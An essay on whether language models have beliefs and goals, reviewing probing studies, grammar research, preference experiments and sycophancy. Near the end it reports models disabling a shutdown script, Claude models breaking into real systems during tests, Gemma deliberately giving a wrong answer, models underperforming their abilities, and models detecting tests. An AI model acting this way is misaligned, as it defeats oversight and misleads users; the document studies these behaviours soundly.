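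Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models because the usual ways of measuring beliefs from behaviour don't work well on them. One way to find out how confident a person is in a claim is to pay her according to how accurate her forecast is. If she gives the claim a probability x, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 80% confident can expect 84 cents on average if she says 80%, but only 80 cents if she says 100%. This method is hard to use on a language model because it can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about being paid.

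They also thought that a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal much, since it only produced text and didn't plan far ahead. This reason is weaker now. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes models that write code, search the web and send emails. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) looks at models' behaviour and finds that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs.

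Herrmann and Levinstein reject the criticism that looking inside a language model is pointless because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for having descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text, but whether it does is an empirical question.

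### Four conditions for a belief

Finding a direction that separates true sentences from false ones isn't enough, because it might represent something else. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right about things that we expect the model to know.
- **Coherence:** it should be roughly consistent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts and two sentences with the same meaning get the same one.
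- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, as an agent relies on beliefs, to decide what to output.

Levinstein and Herrmann show that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish that it has found a model's beliefs. Probes built by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80% on a set of common facts, which contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". After Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had found a property that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

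Researchers can easily add negated statements to a probe's training data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can train a probe only on settled facts, most of which are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists, so the probe might be detecting any of these properties. On disputed questions, such as whether string theory is correct, a claim can be true without being easy to check or accepted by scientists. These are the questions on which we would most like to know what the model believes, but we have no answers against which to check the probe.

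Checking a probe for coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. But many properties besides truth are also coherent, such as being true according to most Westerners. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that a method relying mainly on coherence was fragile.

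Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly for practical reasons, since a probe that works only on the topics used to train it can't reveal anything new. They admit that a model might track the truth in a more piecemeal way, and so have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence of this. In the models they studied, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between statements with and without a negation.

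To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Suppose that someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. Such tests are simpler for grammar. If researchers change "people" from plural to singular inside the model, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. It is harder to say what a change of belief should do, because this depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal is to inform us and one whose goal is to deceive us would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things. Testing for a belief therefore requires an assumption about a goal, as in the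 example of the mouse and the cheese.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They used linear probes, with controls to guard against a probe that does well by learning the task itself instead of reading the information from the model. They applied the probes to the residual stream, which is the running total of activations that each layer adds to and passes on, and to single attention heads, which are small components that move information from earlier words to later ones.

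Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. When the probes were trained on varied data, they found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays.

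The moderate result for coherence makes it hard to determine how confident the model is. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 90% and "Paris is not in France" 40%, for example, we can't say whether the model is 90% or 60% confident that Paris is in France. People are inconsistent too, so we shouldn't require perfect coherence. But the less coherent the readings are, the more they look like responses to a sentence's wording rather than opinions about the world.

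*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also found an internal state that affects what models do but can be wrong. Models rarely retract their incorrect answers, even when they have the knowledge to do so. Probes showed that models tend to represent the answers they stand by as correct and the ones they retract as incorrect, whatever the truth is. Steering this state changed whether they retracted an answer. A false belief should behave this way, but the same model may also have the knowledge that the answer is wrong, and then it is unclear which of the two we should call its belief.

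### Belief, acceptance and thought logging

Friedman and Duede think that probes can't settle such questions, because a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. It might be what philosophers call acceptance, treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent, and reason consistently and accurately from this, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly stable across contexts, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

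The choice of what to look for can also mislead researchers. In one line of experiments, a language model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello seemed to keep a record of the board. Probes for this record gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the pieces as black and white or as the model's and its opponent's. A probe for truth may likewise reflect a concept that is natural for the researchers but not for the model.

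Friedman and Duede borrow two examples from an influential critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never discover that birds fly. We have to observe birds flying before we can ask what feathers contribute. The other example is weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They had to watch fish catch prey to realise that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

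The same finding about a model's internals can also support opposite conclusions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find an internal feature for the word it plans to end on, such as "hat". But an alternative such as "cat" may also influence the words leading up to the rhyme. The philosopher Williams takes this as evidence that the model isn't committed to its plan as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often leave a second plan open when they act. To decide between these readings, we would need to see how the model behaves when its first plan fails.

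Friedman and Duede therefore propose starting with behaviour. Researchers would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. But descriptions of behaviour often already assume something about the mind. Block points out in a later chapter that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. Friedman and Duede suggest classifying a model's outputs as assertions, questions or challenges, but it is hard to say what makes a string of words an assertion without mentioning what the speaker believes or wants others to believe.

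Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets interpretability research the more ambitious goal of building a thought logging system. This system would take a full specification of an AI's algorithm, along with relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of what the AI believes, wants and so on. These attitudes are "propositional" because they are attitudes towards a claim, such as believing or hoping that it will rain. An extended version of the log could also record the AI's reasons, which would help ordinary users, or the mechanisms behind each attitude, which would help scientists.

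Chalmers acknowledges that this is a difficult programme, and that for people we have only piecemeal versions based largely on behaviour. A thought logger would be especially valuable where behaviour fits two attributions equally well, as when Alice calls Bob's bet at poker either to win his money or to flatter him. But its builders would have to decide which internal states to translate as "wants to win", and could check the translation only by seeing whether it helped to predict what the system does. Friedman and Duede are right that findings about internal states need this check. They don't show that findings that pass it are dispensable, and don't claim to, since they expect work on the inside of models to produce useful results too.

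*When role playing do models believe what they say* combines the two kinds of evidence. The researchers made Llama-3.3-70B, and in some tests the smaller Qwen-3-8B, adopt personas by four methods, from light to heavy. They compared statements that have the same truth value today but differ in whether the persona would endorse them. For example, someone from the fifteenth century might agree that the Sun circles the Earth but not that the Moon is made of cheese. If a truth probe shifts for the first falsehood but not the second, the role has changed more than the model's choice of words. The researchers also used behavioural tests of how deep the beliefs went. Models internalised a persona's views to varying degrees, more with some kinds of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) than with others.

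### Grammar as a test case

Theories of grammar are much more precise than theories of belief, so grammar is a good place to check whether a pattern in behaviour matches structure inside a network. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models do learn grammatical structure, and that this affects linguistic theory without replacing it. Their article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries.

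The sceptics they answer compare neural networks to the epicycles Ptolemy used to describe how the planets move. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can approximate any path, so a good fit isn't evidence of how planets really move. If a network can likewise approximate anything, producing good English doesn't show that it contains any grammar.

We can't detect grammar just by checking which sentences are most probable under a model. GPT-2, an early language model, assigns the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is 64 times more probable because its words are more common, so it takes six fewer bits to encode. We therefore can't tell from a code's length alone which pattern made it short.

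Researchers get better evidence by changing one thing at a time. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A model that predicts each word from only the three words before it can get this right only by luck, because "keys" is four words back. In tests of this kind, GPT-2 made the correct verb more probable relative to the incorrect one in all but a few cases.

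Good performance can still come from the wrong rule. A network trained to turn statements into questions from examples like "The dog is hungry" might learn to move the first "is" to the front, or to move the main verb. The two rules agree on that example but differ on "The dog that is barking is hungry", which the first rule turns into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Some networks learned a rule based on word order. Later models, trained on the same data with a different objective, learned the rule based on sentence structure.

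Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, that linguistic theory has identified many of the most important "Real Patterns" of language, and that these help to explain both brains and language models. Their evidence comes from models' outputs, from probes, and from experiments that alter a model's internal states. The models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do, but they represent the kinds of structure that linguists describe. They represent it as positions in a continuous space of activations, a form that linguists didn't expect. This resembles Dennett's second set of frames, since the sharp categories of grammar describe a process that works by degrees.

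In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman explain how philosophers of science use the idea of a real pattern, and suggest that linguistic patterns may raise a further problem about whether language technology and formal linguistics converge. A grammar of English is far shorter than a list of English sentences, so it easily meets Dennett's test for a real pattern. But two grammars can generate exactly the same sentences from different rules, and a network might use a third method that matches neither. If engineers and linguists studying the same language kept arriving at different structures, we couldn't tell which structures were real from how short each description was. Ladyman requires several independent kinds of evidence, which are hard to get here unless the descriptions agree on something.

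The philosopher Raphaël Millière calls Futrell and Mahowald's position "a compelling middle path". In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald cite his commentary and Nefdt and Ladyman's when they call for more research on the inside of models to find out which representations are real. Another commentator, Resnik, doubts that such work will reveal much about people, because a model that matches human behaviour may process sentences by very different steps, on hardware unlike a brain. Futrell and Mahowald agree the differences matter, but think researchers can still use models to form hypotheses about the brain.

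### Where inner structure matters

Dennett thinks we don't need inner structure that matches our beliefs one by one, because his second set of frames shows that we can have the pattern without it. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that many theories of belief don't require inner representations, and that people predicted one another very successfully long before anyone could look inside a brain. But they think attributing beliefs to a language model would be much less helpful if the model had no representation meeting their conditions. Dennett could disagree, since the attribution might still predict what the model does.

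Inner structure isn't sufficient either. A model could contain a perfect record of which sentences are true and never use it, and calling that record a belief wouldn't help anyone predict the model's behaviour. Even a record the model does use might be something it merely accepts rather than believes. Block's argument, if it works, supports only the weaker requirement that the behaviour mustn't come from certain kinds of mechanism.

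A projectible pattern must cover cases that nobody has observed, and inner structure provides evidence about those cases. Someone who had talked to Block's machine for forty minutes would expect it to carry on indefinitely, unless they had seen its table and knew that it must stop after an hour. An observer who had seen a network form only simple questions couldn't predict what it would do with the sentence about the barking dog, but might be able to after finding the rule it uses.

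## How well goals and beliefs predict language models

A programmer asks Google's language model Gemini for help with a project, and the commands it suggests don't work. She realises that Gemini thinks the project uses a different package manager, so she names the right one in her request and tries again. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a similar example to show how easily people attribute beliefs to language models and how often doing so yields useful predictions. On Dennett's account, whether Gemini has beliefs and goals depends on how much of its behaviour such attributions predict.

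### The network, the character and the conversation

"Gemini" can refer to three things. The first is the trained network, which stays the same between conversations. The second is the character the network produces, usually a helpful assistant, though a user can ask for another character, such as a pirate. The third is a single conversation, in which the network's output depends on what both sides have written so far.

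The belief about the package manager belongs to one conversation, because the same network is generating many others in which the project never comes up. A belief that Paris is in France belongs to the network if it shows up in nearly every conversation and under nearly every character. A habit of politeness belongs to the assistant character. Someone who concludes from ten polite conversations that the network wants to be polite will predict the wrong behavior when a user asks it to play a rude waiter.

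Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can change the answer a great deal, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one goal by different means. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent. If we ask a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry.

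One general rule can supply most of the beliefs and desires needed to predict the assistant in each conversation. The assistant usually wants what the user has asked for, and believes what it has been told in the conversation and what the network has learned about the world. This rule takes a few sentences to state, and the user's request fills in the rest. Without such a rule, each conversation would need a new list of beliefs and desires. Those lists would amount to a codebook, which would seem to give up the simplicity that justified the intentional stance.

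Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and express different views in different conversations because it is lying. This hypothesis is harder to test because, if any contradiction can count as a lie, the goal fits every transcript, and we can't predict the next answer without knowing which answer the model expects will please the user.

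### What coding agents add

We have to infer a system's beliefs and desires together from its actions, as with the mouse and the cheese, but a model that only chats takes few actions. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people now do much of what they do through text, and that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs.

They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the responder after it had played the proposer. This is some evidence that it took the other player's position into account.

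Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs, provide much richer evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, write code in several files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. We can predict much of this by attributing to the agent a belief about the state of the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. If a test fails, the agent will probably look for the cause and try again, although we can't predict which lines it will change.

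Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user sets the agent's goal, and the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite Millière's argument that current training methods create shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. An agent's apparent goals might then be a mix of tendencies from the original training text, fine-tuning, the operator's standing instructions and the user's request.

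Borrowed goals and missing memories matter little on Dennett's account. The chess computer's goal came from its designers, and a person with amnesia can still want a drink. The patchwork matters more, because predictions will fail whenever its pieces conflict and we don't know which will determine the behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

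### Machines, actors or minimal agents

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin sorts opinions about chatbots into three groups:

- On the "mindless machines" view, attributing mental states to chatbots is both false and inappropriate.
- On the "mere roleplay" view, it is false but useful, in the way that it helps to think about what a character in a novel wants.
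- On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, chatbots may literally have beliefs and desires of a limited kind, which come in degrees.

People who hold the mindless machines view often say that a language model is just predicting the next word, or just multiplying matrices. Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and a fourth co-author reply in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that we can describe a person's behaviour in terms of neurons without giving up the psychological description, and they see no reason why the two should compete in a language model. They add that "it is predicting the next word" doesn't help us predict which word comes next. Every possible reply fits this description equally well, so we can't use it to shorten a record of the replies.

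Sceptics have a better argument when they point to failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect the student memorised the answers. Language models have made similarly odd mistakes. Many once struggled to count the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, because the network receives chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than individual letters.

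In one riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead. People make a similar mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark and answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah.

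Excuses like these are acceptable if they cover many cases. "It doesn't see letters" is short and lets us predict trouble with rhymes, anagrams and spelling, as well as with counting the letters in "strawberry". If every failure needed its own excuse, the excuses would soon add more length than the attribution saved. Grzankowski and colleagues argue only that people's ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, and that we should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

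The roleplay view explains some strange statements well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a copy of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices. The copy, nicknamed Claudius, said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This stated intention was no use for predicting a delivery, because Claudius had no body. The statement makes more sense as a line that a human shopkeeper might have written.

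Shevlin objects that roleplay normally needs a player. We can predict an angry character on stage because an actor with real intentions is portraying the anger. If nothing in a language model has beliefs or goals, we need another explanation of why treating its character as a helpful assistant predicts the model so well. The network might combine fragments of human writing, much as players in the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse each add to a picture after seeing only a small part of it. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits early models, which drifted between voices, much better than current assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web and work with other agents.

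Dennett could accept that the assistant is a character and still count its beliefs as real. When a coding agent edits a file, the file changes whether or not the model is playing a character. If we can predict the edit from what the character wants, the pattern exists in the system's behavior.

Shevlin proposes separating shallow mental concepts from deep ones. Nausea is deep because it involves particular processes in the body, while belief is shallower because we mostly attribute it from stable behaviour. Shevlin also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. A chess computer would score low on most of them because its "beliefs" concern only the game.

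### A critic who thinks the stance misleads users

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the intentional stance has created a major problem. People instinctively attribute thoughts, feelings and even consciousness to anything that can hold a conversation. Worden thinks this is a mistake, because there is only digital electronics inside the computer. Models reinforce the mistake by writing "I feel" or "I understand", phrases common in their training text. Companies may not want to correct it, since many people use language models partly because they believe the models are intelligent.

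The argument from electronics would also show that people have no beliefs, since a brain contains only cells and chemicals. But Worden's concern about users doesn't depend on that argument. In a survey Shevlin cites of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Someone can correctly predict that a chatbot will try to help, and then wrongly infer that it will be lonely when they log off. Dennett's argument supports only attributions that improve predictions, so it would support attributing loneliness to a chatbot only if doing so helped us predict something that attributing a wish to be helpful does not.

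### Role-play and context

Even plain beliefs are hard to identify in a system that readily goes along with what it is told. Smith and colleagues ran into this problem while studying deception detectors, which are meant to show when a model is trying to mislead someone. To test a detector, researchers need examples of models that are definitely deceiving or definitely honest. A model is deceiving only if it tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some goal, so researchers have to know what the model believes and wants before they can label the examples.

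Smith and colleagues take Dennett's view of belief, so they need some idea of what a system wants before they can infer what it believes. We have a good idea of what animals want, since food, safety and mating explain most of what they do. With language models, we are often unsure what they want as well as what they believe. In a pure conversation, a model's words are its only actions, so we can't check what it says against anything else it does.

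Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a test of honesty. In the scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, where security has failed. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which would count as dishonest on the test. But it also wrote that its posture was "ramrod straight" and that adrenaline was coursing through its veins. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation, since it seemed to be writing fiction.

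In another example, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, it was lying whenever it said it was Qwen. The researchers think the instruction probably changed its belief, because it usually kept saying it was Qwen even when they tried to talk it out of the role. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini also dropped the characters from MASK easily. When the researchers told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini.

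Follow-up questions like these test how stable an attribution is. The belief "I am Qwen" helps predict Gemini's answers to many later questions, while "the documents are safe" stops being useful as soon as someone ends the game. The questions measure how long predictions based on each attribution remain accurate, though they don't draw a sharp line between believing and pretending.

Sometimes a simpler explanation than deception better fits a model's wrong answer. Researchers asked models a question about a virus and added that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, that a wrong one would stop the project, and that the reply had to be a single letter. Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user wouldn't have said so. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma wanted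 both to refuse and to follow the format instruction, and compromised by giving a wrong answer. They add that it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to suppress the explanation.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

We can avoid some of these problems by studying choices with no story to act out. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking it. Every choice involved a trade-off, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions used government policies and software.

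For each kind of choice and each model, Freedman and Toni then fitted a simple formula to the choices in 400 problems:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is the difference between A's rating and B's on one attribute, and each b measures how much weight the model gives that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the "driver" of that choice.

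Freedman and Toni tested the formula on 100 new problems, with the attributes and options in several orders. Across four families of models, each with and without reasoning, it predicted 80.4% of the choices. At that rate, it saves about 0.29 bits per choice, or roughly 340 bits over the 1,200 answers in one test. Stating its five numbers to ten bits each takes only 50 bits. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute as the most important in fewer than one case in 200.

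In these results, five numbers were enough to predict four out of five new choices. This bears on another of Worden's claims, that a theory of a neural network would have to list billions of connection weights, so we can never extrapolate with confidence from the cases we have tested. Worden could fairly reply that this success rate is only an average and that a safety engineer needs guarantees.

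The models' own explanations were less reliable. The attribute they named matched the driver in 61.0% of cases, but this figure is hard to interpret. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver favours the option the model rejected, so a model that always named an attribute favouring its actual choice could score at most about 80%. The models therefore named the driver in roughly three-quarters of the cases where they could have. But often only one or two attributes favoured the chosen option. If the ratings were spread evenly, naming one of those at random would match the driver between 59% and 77% of the time, depending on how often the model picks the option with more advantages.

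Freedman and Toni got clearer evidence by taking 314 cases in which the stated reason differed from the driver and removing the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. To predict what a model will do when the options change, we should therefore rely more on its past choices than on its explanation of the latest one.

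The models' inconsistency also limits these predictions. When Freedman and Toni gave a model the same problem twice, sometimes in a different order, its two choices agreed only 73.3% of the time. They conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning weak, local tendencies to weigh attributes in a certain way. They don't claim that these tendencies extend beyond simple choices between two options.

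### Preferences that form a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a much broader pattern. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to find the probability that a model would choose one over the other. Then they fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

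P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have the same average value, for example, the model should choose each half the time. This description could be much shorter than a list of the model's choices, because 1,000 numbers cover all 124,750 possible pairs.

A utility function can fit well only if the preferences are mostly consistent. If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a holiday, it should prefer a parrot to a holiday. Random answers would break this rule in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models broke it in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense, including some that nobody intended, such as those that placed the model above humans.

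Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is a weak test, because it doesn't show whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a new library to a free concert should also prefer a better library to the same concert. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Then they had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved.

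GPT-5.4, answering without reasoning, passed only 41.3% of these comparisons. The test is strict, because a single dip in the seven steps counts as a failure. If the seven results came in random order with no ties, only one comparison in 5,040 would pass, so the model's preferences clearly followed the improvements to some extent. But a model that always rejected the outcome, however good it became, would pass every time.

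A model's preferences also shift with wording. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the preferences models state with those they reveal in more detailed scenarios. One scenario, about treatment programmes, changed the framing of an option that had promised to save 100 people. Freedman and Toni report that stated and revealed preferences diverged substantially in this study. People are also sensitive to framing, but anyone who attributes a preference to a model based on one wording should check whether it holds under another.

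### Preferences that don't motivate

We expect people to work for what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the functions predicted 94.4% of new choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each request said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was chosen as the best.

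For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome that it ranked high and another for an outcome that it ranked low. Three other language models then judged which version was better without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also made other changes to the requests, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| Change to the request | How often judges preferred the work from the changed request |
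| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The same ranking that saves about 0.7 bits per choice therefore saves almost nothing when we use it to predict which piece of work is better. The models had room to improve, because directly asking them for more effort worked in most cases. They also did worse work for harmful causes, so they didn't ignore the sponsor.

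Someone who attributes preferences to the models could reply that in three of the four groups of outcomes, both options saved lives. A person might care more about one country than another and still write an equally good essay to save people in either. A model might also not believe the sponsor is real. These replies defend the attribution by narrowing what it predicts. "It prefers saving people in this country" then predicts what the model will choose when asked, and perhaps what it will advise. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice about donations was in line with their preferences, but that effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

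Tom Everitt and colleagues measured effort more directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing each model's performance with its separately measured abilities. Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic performed below their abilities, and encouraging them made only a moderate difference. Someone who assumes a model is fully committed to its task will therefore usually overestimate its performance. But each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, so they can learn how much to lower their predictions.

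### What people expect

How well the intentional stance works also depends on the person using it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples in which people saw how a model had answered one question and judged whether it would answer another correctly. The questions came from 79 kinds of task.

When mistakes mattered a great deal, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. If a human solves a hard physics problem, we can safely trust that person to count the letters in a word. People who reasoned the same way about a language model trusted it on questions it got wrong, but they stayed cautious with weaker models because those made obvious mistakes. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that a system can improve without becoming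 easier to predict if its abilities come in combinations people don't expect.

### Sycophancy as a wish or a habit

A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user says, right or wrong. An observer taking the intentional stance would say that the model has worked out what the user thinks and wants to please them. An observer taking the design stance would say that developers rewarded answers that people rated highly, and that people tend to like answers that agree with them.

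Training and a wish to please could both explain why a language model agrees with its users, since training might have produced the wish just as natural selection produced hunger. The two explanations compete only if training produced something simpler, such as a habit of agreeing whenever a sentence begins with "I think". Smith and colleagues describe the same problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably formed a habit.

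We could test a sycophantic model in a similar way. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that she loves it when people prove her wrong, and later makes a doubtful claim. A model that wants to please her should look for mistakes, while one that agrees out of simple habit should still agree. The hint should be indirect, because a model that criticises her after she has asked for criticism may only be following an instruction.

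Developers can reduce sycophancy without knowing whether a model wants to please people or only has a habit of agreeing with their opinions. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure sycophancy from the model's behaviour and adjust its training. But the answer would affect what else we predict. A model that wants to please might also hide bad news or exaggerate its progress on a task. We would have no particular reason to expect either if it only had a habit of agreeing.

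### Resisting shutdown

In some experiments, a model working through a series of tasks learns that the computer will soon shut down. Some models have disabled the shutdown script and carried on. They had been told to finish their tasks and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle, though many people saw the behavior as self-preservation.

We can tell these explanations apart by making the instructions clearer. A model that wants to survive should still resist when told that allowing the shutdown matters more than finishing the tasks, while a model that was confused about its priorities should stop. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind ran this test in 2025, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tried.

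In this setting, "it wants to finish the job" was a better attribution than "it wants to preserve itself", though this doesn't rule out that some models try to preserve themselves. Both explanations involve a goal, so the intentional stance was useful throughout. The mistake was to assume that a machine would have the goal most familiar to us from animals.

Developers use the language of belief in the same way. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

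On this account, the models had a false belief and were at fault for how they held on to it. If they had simply been deceived, accurate information about their surroundings should be enough to prevent it from happening again. But if they tend to ignore evidence that would interrupt a task, they may do the same in situations that have nothing to do with simulations.

### Whether newer models are easier to predict

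The intentional stance predicts language models best when they have a clear request and can act on it, as a coding agent does. It is least reliable when we infer a belief or goal from one kind of behaviour and use it to predict another, such as expecting a model that chooses an outcome to work for it. Better models could narrow this gap, but the evidence is mixed.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent as models grew larger. Ajayi and colleagues didn't find this on their harder test, where reasoning before answering helped more than size:

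| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, reasoning also made models' stated reasons more closely match the factors that drove their choices in three of the four model families. With GPT-5-nano, for example, the match rose from 55% to 75% for choices between policies. The match fell in the fourth family, Ministral, where the reasoning version was a separately trained model.

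Newer models may also be harder to test. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see instructions like those in MASK in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the instructions unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave this answer for instructions from real users. If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, we need to know whether it thinks so before we can infer anything about its goals from its behavior in the test.

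## Companies, agencies and groups of AI agents as holders of goals

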